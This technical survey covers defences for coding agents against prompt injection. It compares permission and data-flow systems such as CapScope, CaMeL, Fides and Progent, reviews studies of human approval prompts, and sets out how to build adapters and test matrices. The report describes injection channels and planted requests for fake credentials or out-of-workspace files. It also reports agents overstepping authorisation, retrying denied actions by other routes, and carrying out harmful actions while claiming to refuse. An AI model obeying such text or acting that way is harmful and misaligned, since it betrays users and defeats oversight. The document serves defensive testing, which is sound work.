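A permission check can guarantee that no action outside the agent's permissions takes effect, however the attacker words the instruction. This guarantee holds only if every action passes through the check, the check interprets paths and commands correctly, and the attacker can't change the permissions. It doesn't cover harmful actions that the permissions allow.

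The two approaches also work well together. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that attacks on an agent using Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded in 6.8% of cases without Progent's policy checks and 0.5% with them.

### CapScope's three rules

Bouras and colleagues built CapScope as an extension to Pi, an open-source coding agent. Each permission in CapScope, called a capability, is a pair written Cap[e, φ], where e is a type of effect (reading files, writing files or executing commands) and φ is a test on the arguments of a tool call. The capability covers a call if the call has that type of effect and its arguments pass the test. For example, a capability to write inside the src folder covers an edit to src/parser.py, but not an edit to the README or a command that runs the tests.

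For shell commands, the test compares the program and its first arguments with an allowlist. It checks each part of a compound command separately, so permission to run pytest, a Python test runner, doesn't cover other commands joined to it.

This is a looser use of "capability" than Hardy's. The model still refers to a file by name, and the harness looks up whether that agent may use it. The harness keeps its list of permitted files outside the context, so the model can't change it.

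Three rules determine which capabilities an agent has and when it can use them:

1. **Minting.** Before any agent reads a file or runs a command, a separate call to a language model predicts what the task will need. This model receives only the user's request and the names of the project's files and folders. Ordinary code checks the prediction and turns it into a ceiling for the whole task.
2. **Derivation.** When the lead agent delegates a step, it requests capabilities for the helper agent. The harness grants a requested capability only if the ceiling contains one with the same type of effect and a test at least as broad. In symbols, Cap[e, φ′] fits under Cap[e, φ] if every argument that passes φ′ also passes φ.
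3. **Invocation.** Before each tool call, the harness checks whether the agent making the call holds a capability that covers it. If not, the harness refuses the call and informs the model.

Text that an agent reads later can influence what the agent proposes, but can't raise the ceiling. The user can approve an extra capability during the task, although the researchers turned this option off in their experiment. The lead agent's own permissions can be narrower than the ceiling, so it may be able to give a helper permission to edit files even if it can't edit them itself.

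### A test runner that can't edit the source

Suppose a developer asks agents to fix a login module's failing tests. The permission ceiling lets agents read the whole project, write in the src folder, and run pytest and a type checker. The lead agent first starts a helper, the runner, which may read the tests folder and run pytest. It later starts a second helper, the patcher, which may edit the source.

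An attacker has tampered with one of the tests so that its output contains the plausible request, mentioned earlier, to replace a signing key. The runner has to read this output to do its job. If the request misleads the runner, the runner proposes an edit to the file that holds the key.

A fixed list of forbidden actions would allow this edit because the file is an ordinary source file. A task-specific policy shared by all the agents would also allow it, because the repair requires one of them to write in src. CapScope blocks the edit because the runner has no write capability. The patcher can still fix the bug, and the harness doesn't need to detect whether the test output is an attack.

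### What the experiment found

The figures given earlier cover only part of this experiment. Bouras and colleagues compared four sets of permissions across five repair tasks and five places for the planted request, with three runs of each combination, for a total of 300 runs. Every run used the same team of a lead agent, a runner, a patcher, and a verifier that reran the tests. An agent that obeyed the planted request left a harmless marker that a normal repair would never produce, and the researchers checked the disk for it after each run.

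| Permissions | Injected action took effect | Repair completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the account can do | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| One fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One policy fitted to the task, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The list of forbidden actions made almost no difference. It covered familiar dangers such as SSH keys and destructive commands, but the planted requests were for ordinary work inside the project. Fitting the policy to the task removed some permissions that no agent needed. CapScope, which also divided the remaining permissions among the agents, produced the largest improvement.

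The next table adds CapScope's results by location to those given earlier for the shared policy, the best of the alternatives.

| Where the request was | Took effect under the shared policy | Took effect under CapScope |
|---|---|---|
| README | 7 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| AGENTS.md | 11 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Skill | 7 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Source comment | 4 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Test output | 4 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

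All three attacks that succeeded under CapScope came through AGENTS.md. With only 15 runs per location, the difference between 3 and 0 could be chance, but a real difference is plausible because the lead agent normally reads AGENTS.md and also decides the helpers' tasks and permissions. Bouras and colleagues explain that the attacks that still succeeded did so either because a helper had broader permissions than its step required or because the planted text influenced the task and permissions a helper received. In both cases the action was within the ceiling, so the rules worked as designed but did not prevent the harm.

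### The cost in failed repairs and time

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that a system of this kind should be judged on wrongly refused actions, delay and the burden on users, as well as on the attacks it prevents. CapScope completed four fewer repairs than the agents with unrestricted permissions. In two of its seven failures, the first prediction omitted permission to write the source file that needed fixing. In two others, the runner worked out the correct edit but the team never passed it to an agent that could make it. In the remaining three, the tests passed but the session ran out of time, which counted as a failure.

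CapScope also took more than twice as long on average. The median was 208 seconds, but five runs that reached the 900-second limit raised the mean. Those runs explain only part of the delay, because the mean without them would still be about 274 seconds. The model's repeated attempts after a refusal also took time. A harness could limit this by stopping after repeated refusals. Claude Code's automatic approval mode, for example, returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session.

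### What CapScope leaves open

The experiment used one small model and five short repairs. Large refactors or dependency upgrades need permissions that are harder to predict from a request and a list of file names, so we expect that more actions would be wrongly refused or that the permission ceiling would be looser. The injected text was also the same under all four conditions, so the results don't show how well CapScope would work against an attacker who had studied it.

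CapScope doesn't protect confidentiality. Even without the shell tool gap described earlier, an agent allowed to read one file and write to another could copy a secret between them, because CapScope checks each call separately and doesn't track where the written text came from.

An agent can also misuse a permission it holds. If the planted request reaches the patcher instead of the runner, CapScope will let the patcher edit any source file it has permission to change.

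*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) enforces capabilities at a lower level, in the kernel, which is the core of the operating system. It runs each agent in an isolated compartment, and the kernel controls which functions the agent can call. The protection came from limiting each compartment to the functions its task needed. Moving an agent into a compartment without those limits didn't make it more secure.

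### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, addresses both which actions an agent takes and where data goes. It divides the work between two models (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026). A privileged model sees the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads untrusted text and extracts the values the plan needs. An interpreter runs the plan and makes the tool calls.

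Suppose the user asks the agent to find Bob's e-mail address in a chat channel and send him a message. The plan is to read the channel, extract the address with the quarantined model, and send the message. An instruction planted in the channel can't add a fourth step, because the privileged model never reads the channel, but it can still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. The labels described earlier guard against this by letting a policy block messages to addresses that came from an untrusted source. They also record who may read each value.

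This protection assumes that the user's request, the system prompt and some of the tools are trustworthy. Retries after errors are another weak point. According to *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL starts each retry as if nothing untrusted had influenced it, even though the new plan depends on error messages from the previous attempt. CaMeL censors those messages to reduce the risk, but this gives no formal guarantee.

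The share of tasks CaMeL completes depends heavily on its policies. *ConfGuard* (2026) reports that CaMeL solves 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, the set of simulated office tasks used in the work on false facts. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, *The LLMbda Calculus* found that turning the policies on roughly halved the share completed, to 37.5%, close to the 36.5% that Choi and colleagues measured in strict mode.

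Nikolaou and colleagues try to reduce wasted work by checking the plan before any tool runs. Their system can require, for example, that a plan get the security team's approval before disconnecting a computer from the network. If a plan breaks a rule, the system shows the privileged model a sequence of steps that would violate the rule, so the model can repair the plan.

Making a plan first suits coding less well than office work. A CaMeL plan can include different steps for different results, but it can't include steps that nobody anticipated, and a developer rarely knows what a repair will involve before reading the error and the code. Bouras and colleagues also point out that CaMeL's evaluation covered web and e-mail agents, not coding agents.

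### When agents delegate to each other

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) that CaMeL's guarantee for one agent doesn't automatically extend to a team. They built a team of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. One agent read the applicants' data from a database, the lead agent had it summarised, and a third agent sent the summary. An instruction planted in the database got the third agent to send the data to an outside address as well.

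The first two agents treated the database text as untrusted data. But the lead agent then included the summary in its request to the third agent. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so the planted text reached its privileged model as trusted input.

The researchers fixed this by sending instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. In their benchmark, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the separate channels. The weakness was rare in these tests, but one working example is enough to show that the original guarantee doesn't hold for teams of agents. Agents completed fewer tasks with the separate channels, though the drop was modest with the strongest models.

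CapScope has a related weakness because planted text can influence the task the lead agent writes for a helper. Its ceiling still limits what the helper can do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes another approach, in which a classifier reviews a task when an agent delegates it and again when the helper returns its results. The first review is needed because the helper receives the lead agent's instructions as if they came from the user.

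### Fides: labels for trust and secrecy

Fides, from Microsoft, also tracks data, but it doesn't require a complete plan in advance. It gives each piece of data two labels, one for whether the data is trusted and one for who may read it (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*).

When the agent combines data, the result gets the stricter label. Anything derived partly from an untrusted source is untrusted. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both:

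{Ana, Ben, Carla} ∩ {Ben, Carla, Dev} = {Ben, Carla}

Before each tool call, Fides checks the labels against a policy. One rule allows an action with serious consequences only if nothing untrusted influenced the decision to take it. Another lets the agent send information only if every recipient is allowed to read it. The second rule limits what an attacker can learn, though an injection can still mislead the agent.

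In a simple version of this system, reading an untrusted e-mail makes the model's whole context untrusted, and the policy then blocks most of what the model might do next. Fides therefore stores untrusted results in variables. The model can pass a variable to a tool without seeing its contents, or have a separate model without tools answer a question about them. The full design can limit that answer to yes or no. A policy may then let the main model act on the answer, since a single yes or no can't carry an instruction.

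Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, leaving out the limit on answers. Against an ordinary agent, 152 injections succeeded, compared with 21 against Fides without its policy checks and none against Fides with them. None succeeded against the ordinary agent with policy checks either, so the variables mainly help the agent complete more of its work under the policy.

| Agent | Office tasks completed | Travel | Banking | Slack |
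|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Fides with policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Fides completed about 50% of the tasks on average across the four groups, compared with 84% for the ordinary agent and 42% for the ordinary agent with policy checks. A stronger model, o1, used the variables better and widened Fides's lead over the ordinary agent with policy checks to 16 percentage points. Both models are old now, so a current one might do better.

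Planted text can still affect the agent even when no injection succeeds. For example, a malicious e-mail could make the agent write an empty summary. Fides also blocks only direct flows of secret data, so someone who can observe the order of the agent's tool calls may still learn a little about that data.

Some of the failures would remain even with a better model. Many banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and Fides blocked these by design because the file was untrusted. Coding agents also follow instructions from a file when they run the build steps in a README. A developer could label the README as trusted, but then Fides would no longer protect against a tampered one.

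Shell commands are also hard to track because they can read many files without naming them. *Flowsh* (2026) describes a shell that records which files and network data each command reads. The shell holds back the command's changes until they pass a policy check, and keeps labels on files between sessions. If a command violates the policy, the harness can ask the user. This could help with the confidentiality problem that CapScope leaves open.

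### Progent: permissions that change during the task

Progent checks each tool call against a policy, which is a list of rules about tools and their arguments, such as one that allows Slack messages only to Alice. It blocks any call that no rule allows, but it doesn't track data flow. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent gets more information. Developers and organisations can add standing rules that these changes can't override.

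Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out a to-do list in an e-mail. At first, the agent is only allowed to search for that e-mail. The tasks on the list are to summarise recent messages and post the summary to the user's Slack account, so the agent needs more tools. One of the recent messages contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. The list and the planted instruction both arrive in tool outputs, and either could lead the model to propose broader permissions.

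Progent compares each proposed policy with the current one. The new one takes effect automatically only if the current policy already allows every tool call that the new one allows. Otherwise, it needs approval. A solver, a program that settles logical questions by exact rules, makes this comparison. Planted text can therefore influence the proposal but can't prevent the solver from detecting that it would widen the agent's permissions.

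On AgentDojo, Progent's first policy alone reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 2.5%. With policy updates, the rate fell to 1.0%, even when Progent approved every expansion automatically. It fell to 0% when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, but this is a best case because Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness. Only 6% of the policy updates were expansions.

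Progent can't stop an attack that uses only the calls the task needs. This is probably why it stopped only some of Choi and colleagues' attacks that used false facts. Rules about tools and arguments may not detect that the agent has mistaken a stranger for a maintainer.

The four systems differ mainly in where permission comes from and whether they track data.

| System | Where permission comes from | Can it expand during the task? | Tracks data flow? |
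|---|---|---|---|
| CapScope | The user's request and the project's file names | Only if the user approves | No |
| Progent | The user's request, standing rules and later updates | Only with approval, which can be automatic | No |
| CaMeL | A plan based on the user's request, plus policies for tools | No, except through a new plan after an error | Yes |
| Fides | Policies for tools, applied to labels on data | No, and untrusted text in the context reduces it | Yes |

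For a coding agent, CapScope seems the most practical of the four, because it lets the agent read errors and change its approach. It is also the only one with results reported here from actual code repairs. But a team that has to protect secrets also needs a safeguard such as data-flow tracking or an environment without credentials.

### How well people review approval requests

CapScope and Progent can both ask a person when an agent needs more permission. This works only if the person reads the request and understands what it would allow.

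Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this rate alone doesn't show carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they seem to pay more attention when reviewing a whole plan.

Anthropic also describes a controlled study in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

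The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers may be more careful on their own machines. Anthropic also published the study to support its decision to make automatic approval the default. But the refusal rate was only 13.6%, so even developers who refused dangerous commands several times as often would still approve many of them.

Approval prompts often don't give people enough information to decide. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports had both problems). For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do. The 0DIN attack relied on a similar step.

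In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people without professional software backgrounds. They supervised a simulated assistant that took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. People who decided on every action approved those seven 40.3% of the time. Their approval rates ranged from 21% for a public post about the user's travels to 88% for a call to confirm a flight, so they were not just approving everything. Some may have wanted the extra help. The assistant overstepped without any planted instruction.

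Another group first chose a rule (allow, ask or never) for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the out-of-scope actions they were asked about, so being able to think about the rules calmly in advance may have protected them less than we might expect. Yan later assigned extra participants only to this group to balance the numbers, so the comparison isn't fully randomised.

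People also look for ways to avoid permission prompts. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with them turned off. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that products' methods for reducing prompts either treat more actions as trusted or depend on a correctly configured sandbox.

Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study with paid testers, and its performance didn't fall as sessions got longer. But it is also a model, so it can't guarantee protection. In an earlier Anthropic evaluation, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. The company advises against using it in place of careful human review for critical infrastructure.

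Human approval is probably most useful for a few important decisions, such as accepting a plan or widening a policy. Progent's policy expansions are a good example, because fixed rules handle the other 94% of updates. The approval request should state what new access the agent would gain, since the command alone often doesn't make this clear.

A user's refusal may not end the attempt, because agents are designed to look for another route after a request is denied (*Let the Agent Do It?*, 2026). The harness has to apply the refusal to other ways of doing the same thing, or the user may face a series of similar requests and eventually approve one.

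Developers can also review the agent's actions afterwards, but *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that only 20% of the developers it studied logged or audited them. It recommends checkpoints that let users undo unwanted changes. These would help with a bad edit to the source code, but can't recover a key the agent has already sent to someone else.

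## Testing each channel through each agent adapter

An adapter connects one agent product to a common test system. It starts the product, supplies the task, files and tools, and records what the agent did, so a tester can run the same case on Codex, Claude Code and other agents. If the adapter turns off permission prompts or fails to record a tool call, the test result may not match how the agent behaves in normal use.

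### Tencent's adapter for DeepSeek Harness

Tencent Zhuque Lab's *A.I.G Red Team's DeepSeek Harness test* explains how one adapter works. In August 2026, the lab tested DeepSeek Harness, an open-source program for building agents, with its own testing tool, AI-Infra-Guard. In each run, the adapter did the following:

1. It built the injected text and attached it to a tool that would return it to the agent.
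2. It created separate test files for the run.
3. It started DeepSeek Harness through a small driver program.
4. It read the session events that the harness had logged.
5. It rebuilt those events into a trace, which is a standard record of messages, tool calls and results, and passed the trace to two judges.

Six tools supplied outside content, such as web pages, documents and skills. Another eight simulated sensitive actions, such as sending an e-mail or running a command. These eight only recorded the name, arguments and time of each call and returned a made-up result, so the agent could attempt something harmful without doing damage.

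The lab tested every combination of 16 kinds of content, 2 formats (plain text and real files), 35 attack goals and 13 ways of writing the attack, for a total of 14,560 runs. Two judges scored the runs. The first applied fixed rules, such as whether the agent had called a sensitive tool with the attacker's arguments. The second was a language model that read the whole trace. Attacks fully succeeded in 5.6% of runs according to the rules and 5.3% according to the model.

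For some kinds of content, the success rate depended heavily on whether the attack was delivered as plain text or as a file. Judged by the rules, attacks in chat messages succeeded in 9.5% of runs as plain text and 1.3% as files. Attacks that used hidden Unicode characters never succeeded as plain text but succeeded in 25.5% of runs as files. Pasting a file's contents into a prompt therefore doesn't test what happens when the agent opens the file.

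The kind of goal mattered even more. Three of the 35 goals only required the model to repeat a marker in its answer, and these succeeded in 35.7% of runs according to the model judge. The other 32 required a sensitive tool call and succeeded in 2.5%. The three marker goals produced more than half of the full successes. A suite that only checks whether the model repeats a marker will greatly overstate how often the agent takes a harmful action.

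The lab used its own tools in place of ordinary ones, tested one model (DeepSeek V4 Flash) and added no extra protection, so these rates don't describe DeepSeek Harness as a developer would install it. The lab also delivered skills as the result of a test tool, so the runs don't show how an agent treats a skill that its harness loads in the usual way.

### Why the same model gives different results

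Two adapters can give different results even for the same product and model. Suppose one adapter runs Claude Code unattended in its default mode and the other uses bypassPermissions. If a planted instruction misleads the model equally often in both, the first adapter will still record fewer harmful effects, because in default mode Claude Code will block any call that needs approval.

| What the adapter changes | Example | Possible error |
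|---|---|---|
| Which instruction files load, and in what order | It starts Codex in a different folder, or adds a CLAUDE.md file that stops Claude Code from reading AGENTS.md | The planted text never reaches the model, and the tester records resistance |
| The role of a message | It pastes a tool's output into an ordinary user message | The planted text gets more authority than in the real product |
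| Permissions | It turns off approval prompts so that runs can finish unattended | The agent does things that a real user would have had a chance to stop |
| The log | It saves the final answer but not every tool call | The tester misses an action that the agent didn't mention |

*EVOMAL* (2026), which studied how planted skills influence the new skills that agents write, tested Claude Code in a setup far from normal use. Claude Code ran unattended with permission prompts off, connected to a DeepSeek model through a proxy that translated between the two companies' formats. The DeepSeek model also needed a limit of 50 turns to finish its work. This setup was reasonable for checking whether the attack worked in another harness, but the result is weak evidence of how Claude Code behaves with a Claude model and normal permissions.

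*CodeIPI*, a benchmark in the UK government's Inspect Evals collection, gives coding agents 35 bug-fixing tasks with planted instructions and 10 without. On April 14, 2026, its maintainers fixed a scorer that had not been checking tool results for fake secrets. The published results date from five days earlier, so they may count some agents as resistant even though a secret appeared in their tool results.

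The harness also affects the outcome. In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) ran the same model on the same project through different harnesses. The project's setup instructions directed the agent to install packages from an untrusted source. When that source was an address on the same machine, the agent avoided or flagged the problem before installing anything in 10 of 10 runs through one harness and 9 of 30 through another. When the source was an outside website, it did so in 0 of 10 runs through the first harness and 10 of 10 through the second.

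*AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with eight models in three harnesses. The harnesses' average scores were within two points on a 100-point scale, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 59.0 in OpenClaw and 43.8 in Hermes, while GLM-5 did better in Hermes. *AgentCanary* attributes part of DeepSeek's drop to Hermes's stricter tool permissions, which left more runs unfinished. The score includes task completion as well as safety, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean the agent did more harm.

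*SkillHarm* (2026) reports that attacks through skills succeeded more often against GPT-5.4 in Codex than in OpenCode. For Claude Opus 4.7, one of the two kinds of attack succeeded much more often in OpenCode than in Claude Code.

*Trojan Horse* (2026) combined several models with several harnesses and concluded instead that an agent's security depends mainly on the model, with the harness only adjusting the result. This may be true on average, but Bagmar and Saraf's reversal shows that a particular combination can differ from the average. A tester should therefore report results for each combination of model, harness and adapter settings.

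Comparisons between harnesses also depend on how the researchers developed the attacks. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* that indirect attacks on GPT-5.2 succeeded in 46.7% of cases in OpenAI's Agents SDK and 35.6% in OpenClaw. But they had first refined the attacks against a stand-in agent, giving the Agents SDK with GPT-5.1 as an example. We would expect attacks refined in the Agents SDK to work best there, which may explain some of the gap.

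### Testing the boundary without a model

Before testing a whole agent, it makes sense to check whether the harness and adapter enforce their limits. The tester replaces the model with a script that proposes one fixed tool call, then checks whether the call takes effect. This test doesn't depend on a model recognising an attack, so if a forbidden call succeeds, the boundary has failed.

None of the sources describes exactly this setup, but *EVOMAL*'s proxy suggests it is practical. If a harness can send its queries to another company's model, it can probably send them to a local program that returns a scripted reply. The tool call in that reply then goes through the harness's normal permission checks. Running the command directly in the sandbox would skip those checks.

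A basic set has four scripted calls:

- create an empty marker file outside the workspace;
- read a fake credential;
- connect to a test server inside the container;
- create a file inside the workspace, which should succeed.

The script should try both the file tools and the shell where possible, because Claude Code's shell sandbox doesn't cover its file tools. Every call should appear in the adapter's trace, whether or not the harness allowed it. If a call is missing, the adapter can't reliably show what a real model tried to do.

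The expected results depend on the product. Codex's default sandbox lets commands read most of the user's files, so a successful read of a fake key in the home folder would match its documented behaviour. Without a record of the intended boundary, a tester can't tell whether it failed or never existed. *How to Red Team Coding Agents*, a guide from the AI testing software company Promptfoo, recommends writing down the boundary before creating any tests, including which folders the agent may write to, which environment variables it may read, which tools it has and whether it can use the network.

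A failed call doesn't prove that the boundary worked. AbsoluteJS found this problem in its published package of security tests for agents. Before version 0.15.0, the package's network tests accepted any error as proof that a security control had blocked the connection. One test used an address that could never resolve, so it would have passed without any protection. The package now requires the error message to name the control that refused the call.

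A safer test uses a destination that would answer if the boundary failed. The tester can run a small server inside the container and give it a name ending in .test, a suffix reserved for testing that no public website can use. The connection should succeed and appear in the server's log when the boundary is off, but once the boundary is on, the harness should refuse the connection and the log should stay empty.

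The draft *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026), from the security-testing standards organisation AMTSO, apply the same principle to attacks. They say that a test case is normally valid only if the harmful outcome can occur without the protection being tested. They also recommend checking this before and after the main test, in case a model update or a broken tool has changed the result.

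### Twelve cells for each adapter

The full test uses a real model. For each of the four channels, the tester runs three versions of a fixture, which is the project, skill, tool output or page prepared for the test. One version contains a request for a fake credential, another contains a request to create a marker outside the workspace, and the third contains a benign instruction that the agent should follow or use.

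This gives 4 × 3 = 12 cells. With 3 adapters and 20 repetitions, there are 12 × 3 × 20 = 720 runs, of which 480 contain a forbidden request and 240 contain only a benign instruction. Twenty repetitions can reveal a common failure but can't rule out a rare one.

This matrix is inferred from the channels and incidents described earlier, not taken from a published test suite. The two forbidden requests test different limits, because an agent can leak a secret from inside its workspace or leave the workspace without accessing a secret.

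The benign cells are needed because an agent could pass all the others by ignoring every instruction file, skill, tool result and web page. In each forbidden-request run, the user also asks for a legitimate task, which the agent should still complete. In CodeIPI, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each resisted 85.7% of the injections, but GPT-4o completed 73.3% of all tasks and GPT-4o mini only 44.4%. GPT-4o mini may have resisted some injections only because it struggled to do the work, so tests should measure both resistance and task completion.

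The injected text should be a plain, one-sentence instruction to take the action, with no false claims and no attempt to hide it. Using the same sentence in every channel makes the channels easier to compare. The results then show how an agent handles an ordinary misplaced instruction, not how it would handle a skilled attacker. In Tencent's tests, the plainest form of attack succeeded in less than 6% of runs, and the most successful form in about 17%.

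| Channel | Fixture | Legitimate task | Benign instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project instruction files | An AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file in a small project | Fix a failing test | Add a one-line entry to the change log |
| Skills | A local skill for converting a sample file | Convert the file | Write dates in a particular format |
| Tool outputs | A test program that prints an error message | Fix the fault | Use the value that the message gives for a missing setting |
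| Web pages | A documentation page for an invented library | Write a function that uses the library | Use the option name given on the page |

The benign instructions should contain details that the model couldn't guess, such as an invented option name. If that name appears in the finished code, the model almost certainly received and used the page. This shows that the channel works through the adapter, but each run with a forbidden request still needs its own proof that the request reached the model.

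### The forbidden effects

The forbidden effects are the same in all four channels. For the credential request, each run has a new fake secret in a file in the container's home folder. The run fails if that secret appears somewhere another person could read it, such as a commit, the test server's log or the final answer. If the model reads the secret without passing it on, that counts as a separate result, because it may have followed part of the request.

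In Promptfoo's *Coding Agent Plugins*, a marker that starts in a command's output similarly counts as a failure only if it also appears somewhere else, such as the agent's response. Otherwise, every agent that reads the output would fail.

For the second request, the forbidden effect is a new file with a particular name outside the workspace. Promptfoo recommends checking for it from outside the agent's environment and comparing the fingerprints of protected files before and after the run. If the file exists, the tester still has to use the trace to connect it to a tool call by the agent.

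An agent's final answer isn't enough to show whether it obeyed a request for credentials or a request to leave its workspace. Chen and colleagues found that agents built with OpenAI's and Google's toolkits often carried out a harmful action and then refused it. A tester who read only the refusal would wrongly count the run as safe.

### Proof that the text reached the model

If the injected instruction never reaches the model, the test can't show whether the agent would resist it. Each fixture should therefore include a unique tag near the request, and the adapter should look for that tag in the queries the harness sends to the model. A proxy between the harness and the model provider can record these queries.

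If a product doesn't allow a proxy, the session log may be enough for tool outputs and skills. It may not be enough for AGENTS.md, because the harness loads that file without a tool call. The file's presence on disk doesn't show that the harness loaded it during the test.

Tencent's results show how much undelivered text can affect a success rate. By the rules, 7.6% of its runs had at least a partial effect, and another 21.6% delivered the text without any effect the judge could identify. Tencent doesn't break down the remaining 70.8%, which may include both refusals and runs in which the text never arrived. If none of those runs delivered the text, full successes would be about 19% of the runs that tested the model, compared with 5.6% of all runs.

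| Channel | What proves delivery |
|---|---|
| Project instruction files | The file's tag in the first query, or in a later query for a nested file |
| Skills | The tag from the body of SKILL.md in a query after the skill loads |
| Tool outputs | The tag in the tool result that the harness sends back to the model |
| Web pages | A request in the test server's log, and the page's tag in a query to the model |

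The idea of tagging different parts of a fixture separately is inferred from the loading rules described earlier. Separate tags are most useful where products load the same material at different times.

### Nested instruction files

Suppose a project has one instruction file in its top folder and another in a subfolder. The user starts the agent in the top folder and asks it to fix code in the subfolder. Claude Code will load the subfolder's file during the task, but Codex won't.

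If the planted request is in the lower file, Codex will probably look safer, but this may be because its model never received the request. The tester can make the comparison fairer by starting both agents in the subfolder, where both load the two files from the beginning. Starting at the top is still worth testing because it shows what each product does in ordinary use.

The test should put the same text in each product's preferred file. The container also needs a clean home folder and clean parent folders, so no other instruction files or settings affect what loads.

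### Skills that load and skills that don't

A skill needs one tag in its description and another in its body. In the first check, the user's task matches the description, and both tags should reach the model if it chooses the skill. In the second, the task is unrelated to the skill, so the description's tag may reach the model but the body's tag should not. If the body's tag does, the adapter may be loading the whole skill at the start, and the test would then run under different conditions from the real product.

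Models won't load the skill every time, so some runs may not deliver the planted text. Naming the skill in the user's request makes delivery more reliable, but it may also make the model more likely to follow the skill's instructions. The tester should therefore keep those runs separate from the ones in which the model loaded the skill without being told to.

### Standard output and standard error

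Command-line programs normally write results to standard output, and warnings and error messages to standard error. A harness might merge the two streams, truncate them or omit one, and an adapter might record something different from what the model receives.

The scripted model from the boundary test runs a small program that prints one tag to standard output and a different tag to standard error. The tester then checks which tags appear in the harness's next query. The main test can put its request in any stream whose tag appears. A request in a stream whose tag is missing would test nothing, because it would not reach the model.

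The harness may also present the two streams differently to the model, for example by labeling one as an error. Testing the second stream in full would add 180 runs (3 instructions × 3 adapters × 20 repetitions), which is worthwhile only if the quick check shows such a difference.

### A local test page

The server inside the container hosts the page, so nobody outside the test can encounter the planted text, whereas visitors to Monperrus's website could.

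Some web tools can't open a page that exists only in a container. Codex, for example, searches an index by default, and the page won't be in it. Codex could download the page with a shell command if the tester allowed a connection to the server, but the text would arrive as command output. In that case, the tester should mark the web cell as not tested rather than passed.

Claude Code's page reader needs two delivery checks. The HTTP request in the server's log shows that the tool opened the page, and the reader's query shows that the page's text reached the model that reads it. If the planted request reaches the reader but not the main model, the reader may have filtered it out, but this isn't evidence that the main model resisted the request.

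### Keeping runs independent

Coding agents change the projects they work on, so a marker left by one run could cause a false failure in the next. They can also keep memories, approved permissions and cached results between runs. The table gives the main precautions and their basis.

| Precaution | Why it helps | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Use a new container and project copy for each run | Earlier changes can't affect the result | Promptfoo, AMTSO and Li and colleagues |
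| Create a new fake secret and marker name each time | The tester can identify evidence from another run | Promptfoo |
| Start with an empty server log | An old connection can't count as a new one | Promptfoo |
| Fail the run if a required security report is missing | A broken check can't pass as a safe result | Promptfoo |
| Record the model, harness, tools and settings | Others can tell what the result applies to | AMTSO |
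| Record fingerprints of the planted files | The tester can confirm which text was on disk | Inference from Plugin4Shell |
| Mix the order of adapters and cells | A model update during the test is less likely to affect only one adapter | Inference from AMTSO's warning about updates |

Promptfoo recommends determining whether a failure came from the model, the harness, missing evidence or contamination from another run. This should happen before anyone changes the model's training or the sandbox, because a marker left over from an earlier run needs a different fix than an agent that carried out an injected request.

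In a test for indirect prompt injection, the user's request has to be harmless and the unsafe request has to come only through the channel. Otherwise, the test can't show whether the agent obeyed the planted text or the user. Promptfoo's advice on how to write tasks suits a different test, because in its guide the user directly requests something unsafe, such as including a diagnostic token in a summary.

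### What the published suites cover

A tester can reuse parts of existing suites, but none of the four compared here covers the whole matrix.

HOL's *Canary Commons*, the simplest collection, contains 100 short cases with synthetic markers and no real credentials or destructive commands. Each case includes the expected behaviour, which is usually to ignore the planted instruction and continue with the user's task. The collection doesn't include complete projects, so the tester has to build them.

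None of the collection's cases asks for a credential from elsewhere on the machine or for a file outside the workspace. The cases that test sending data out use only a marker already in the planted text and send it to a reserved address that can't resolve, so an ordinary connection error could look like a successful block, as in AbsoluteJS's old tests. The collection also labels one case in five as held out from training, but publishes those cases with the rest, so a developer could still train on them.

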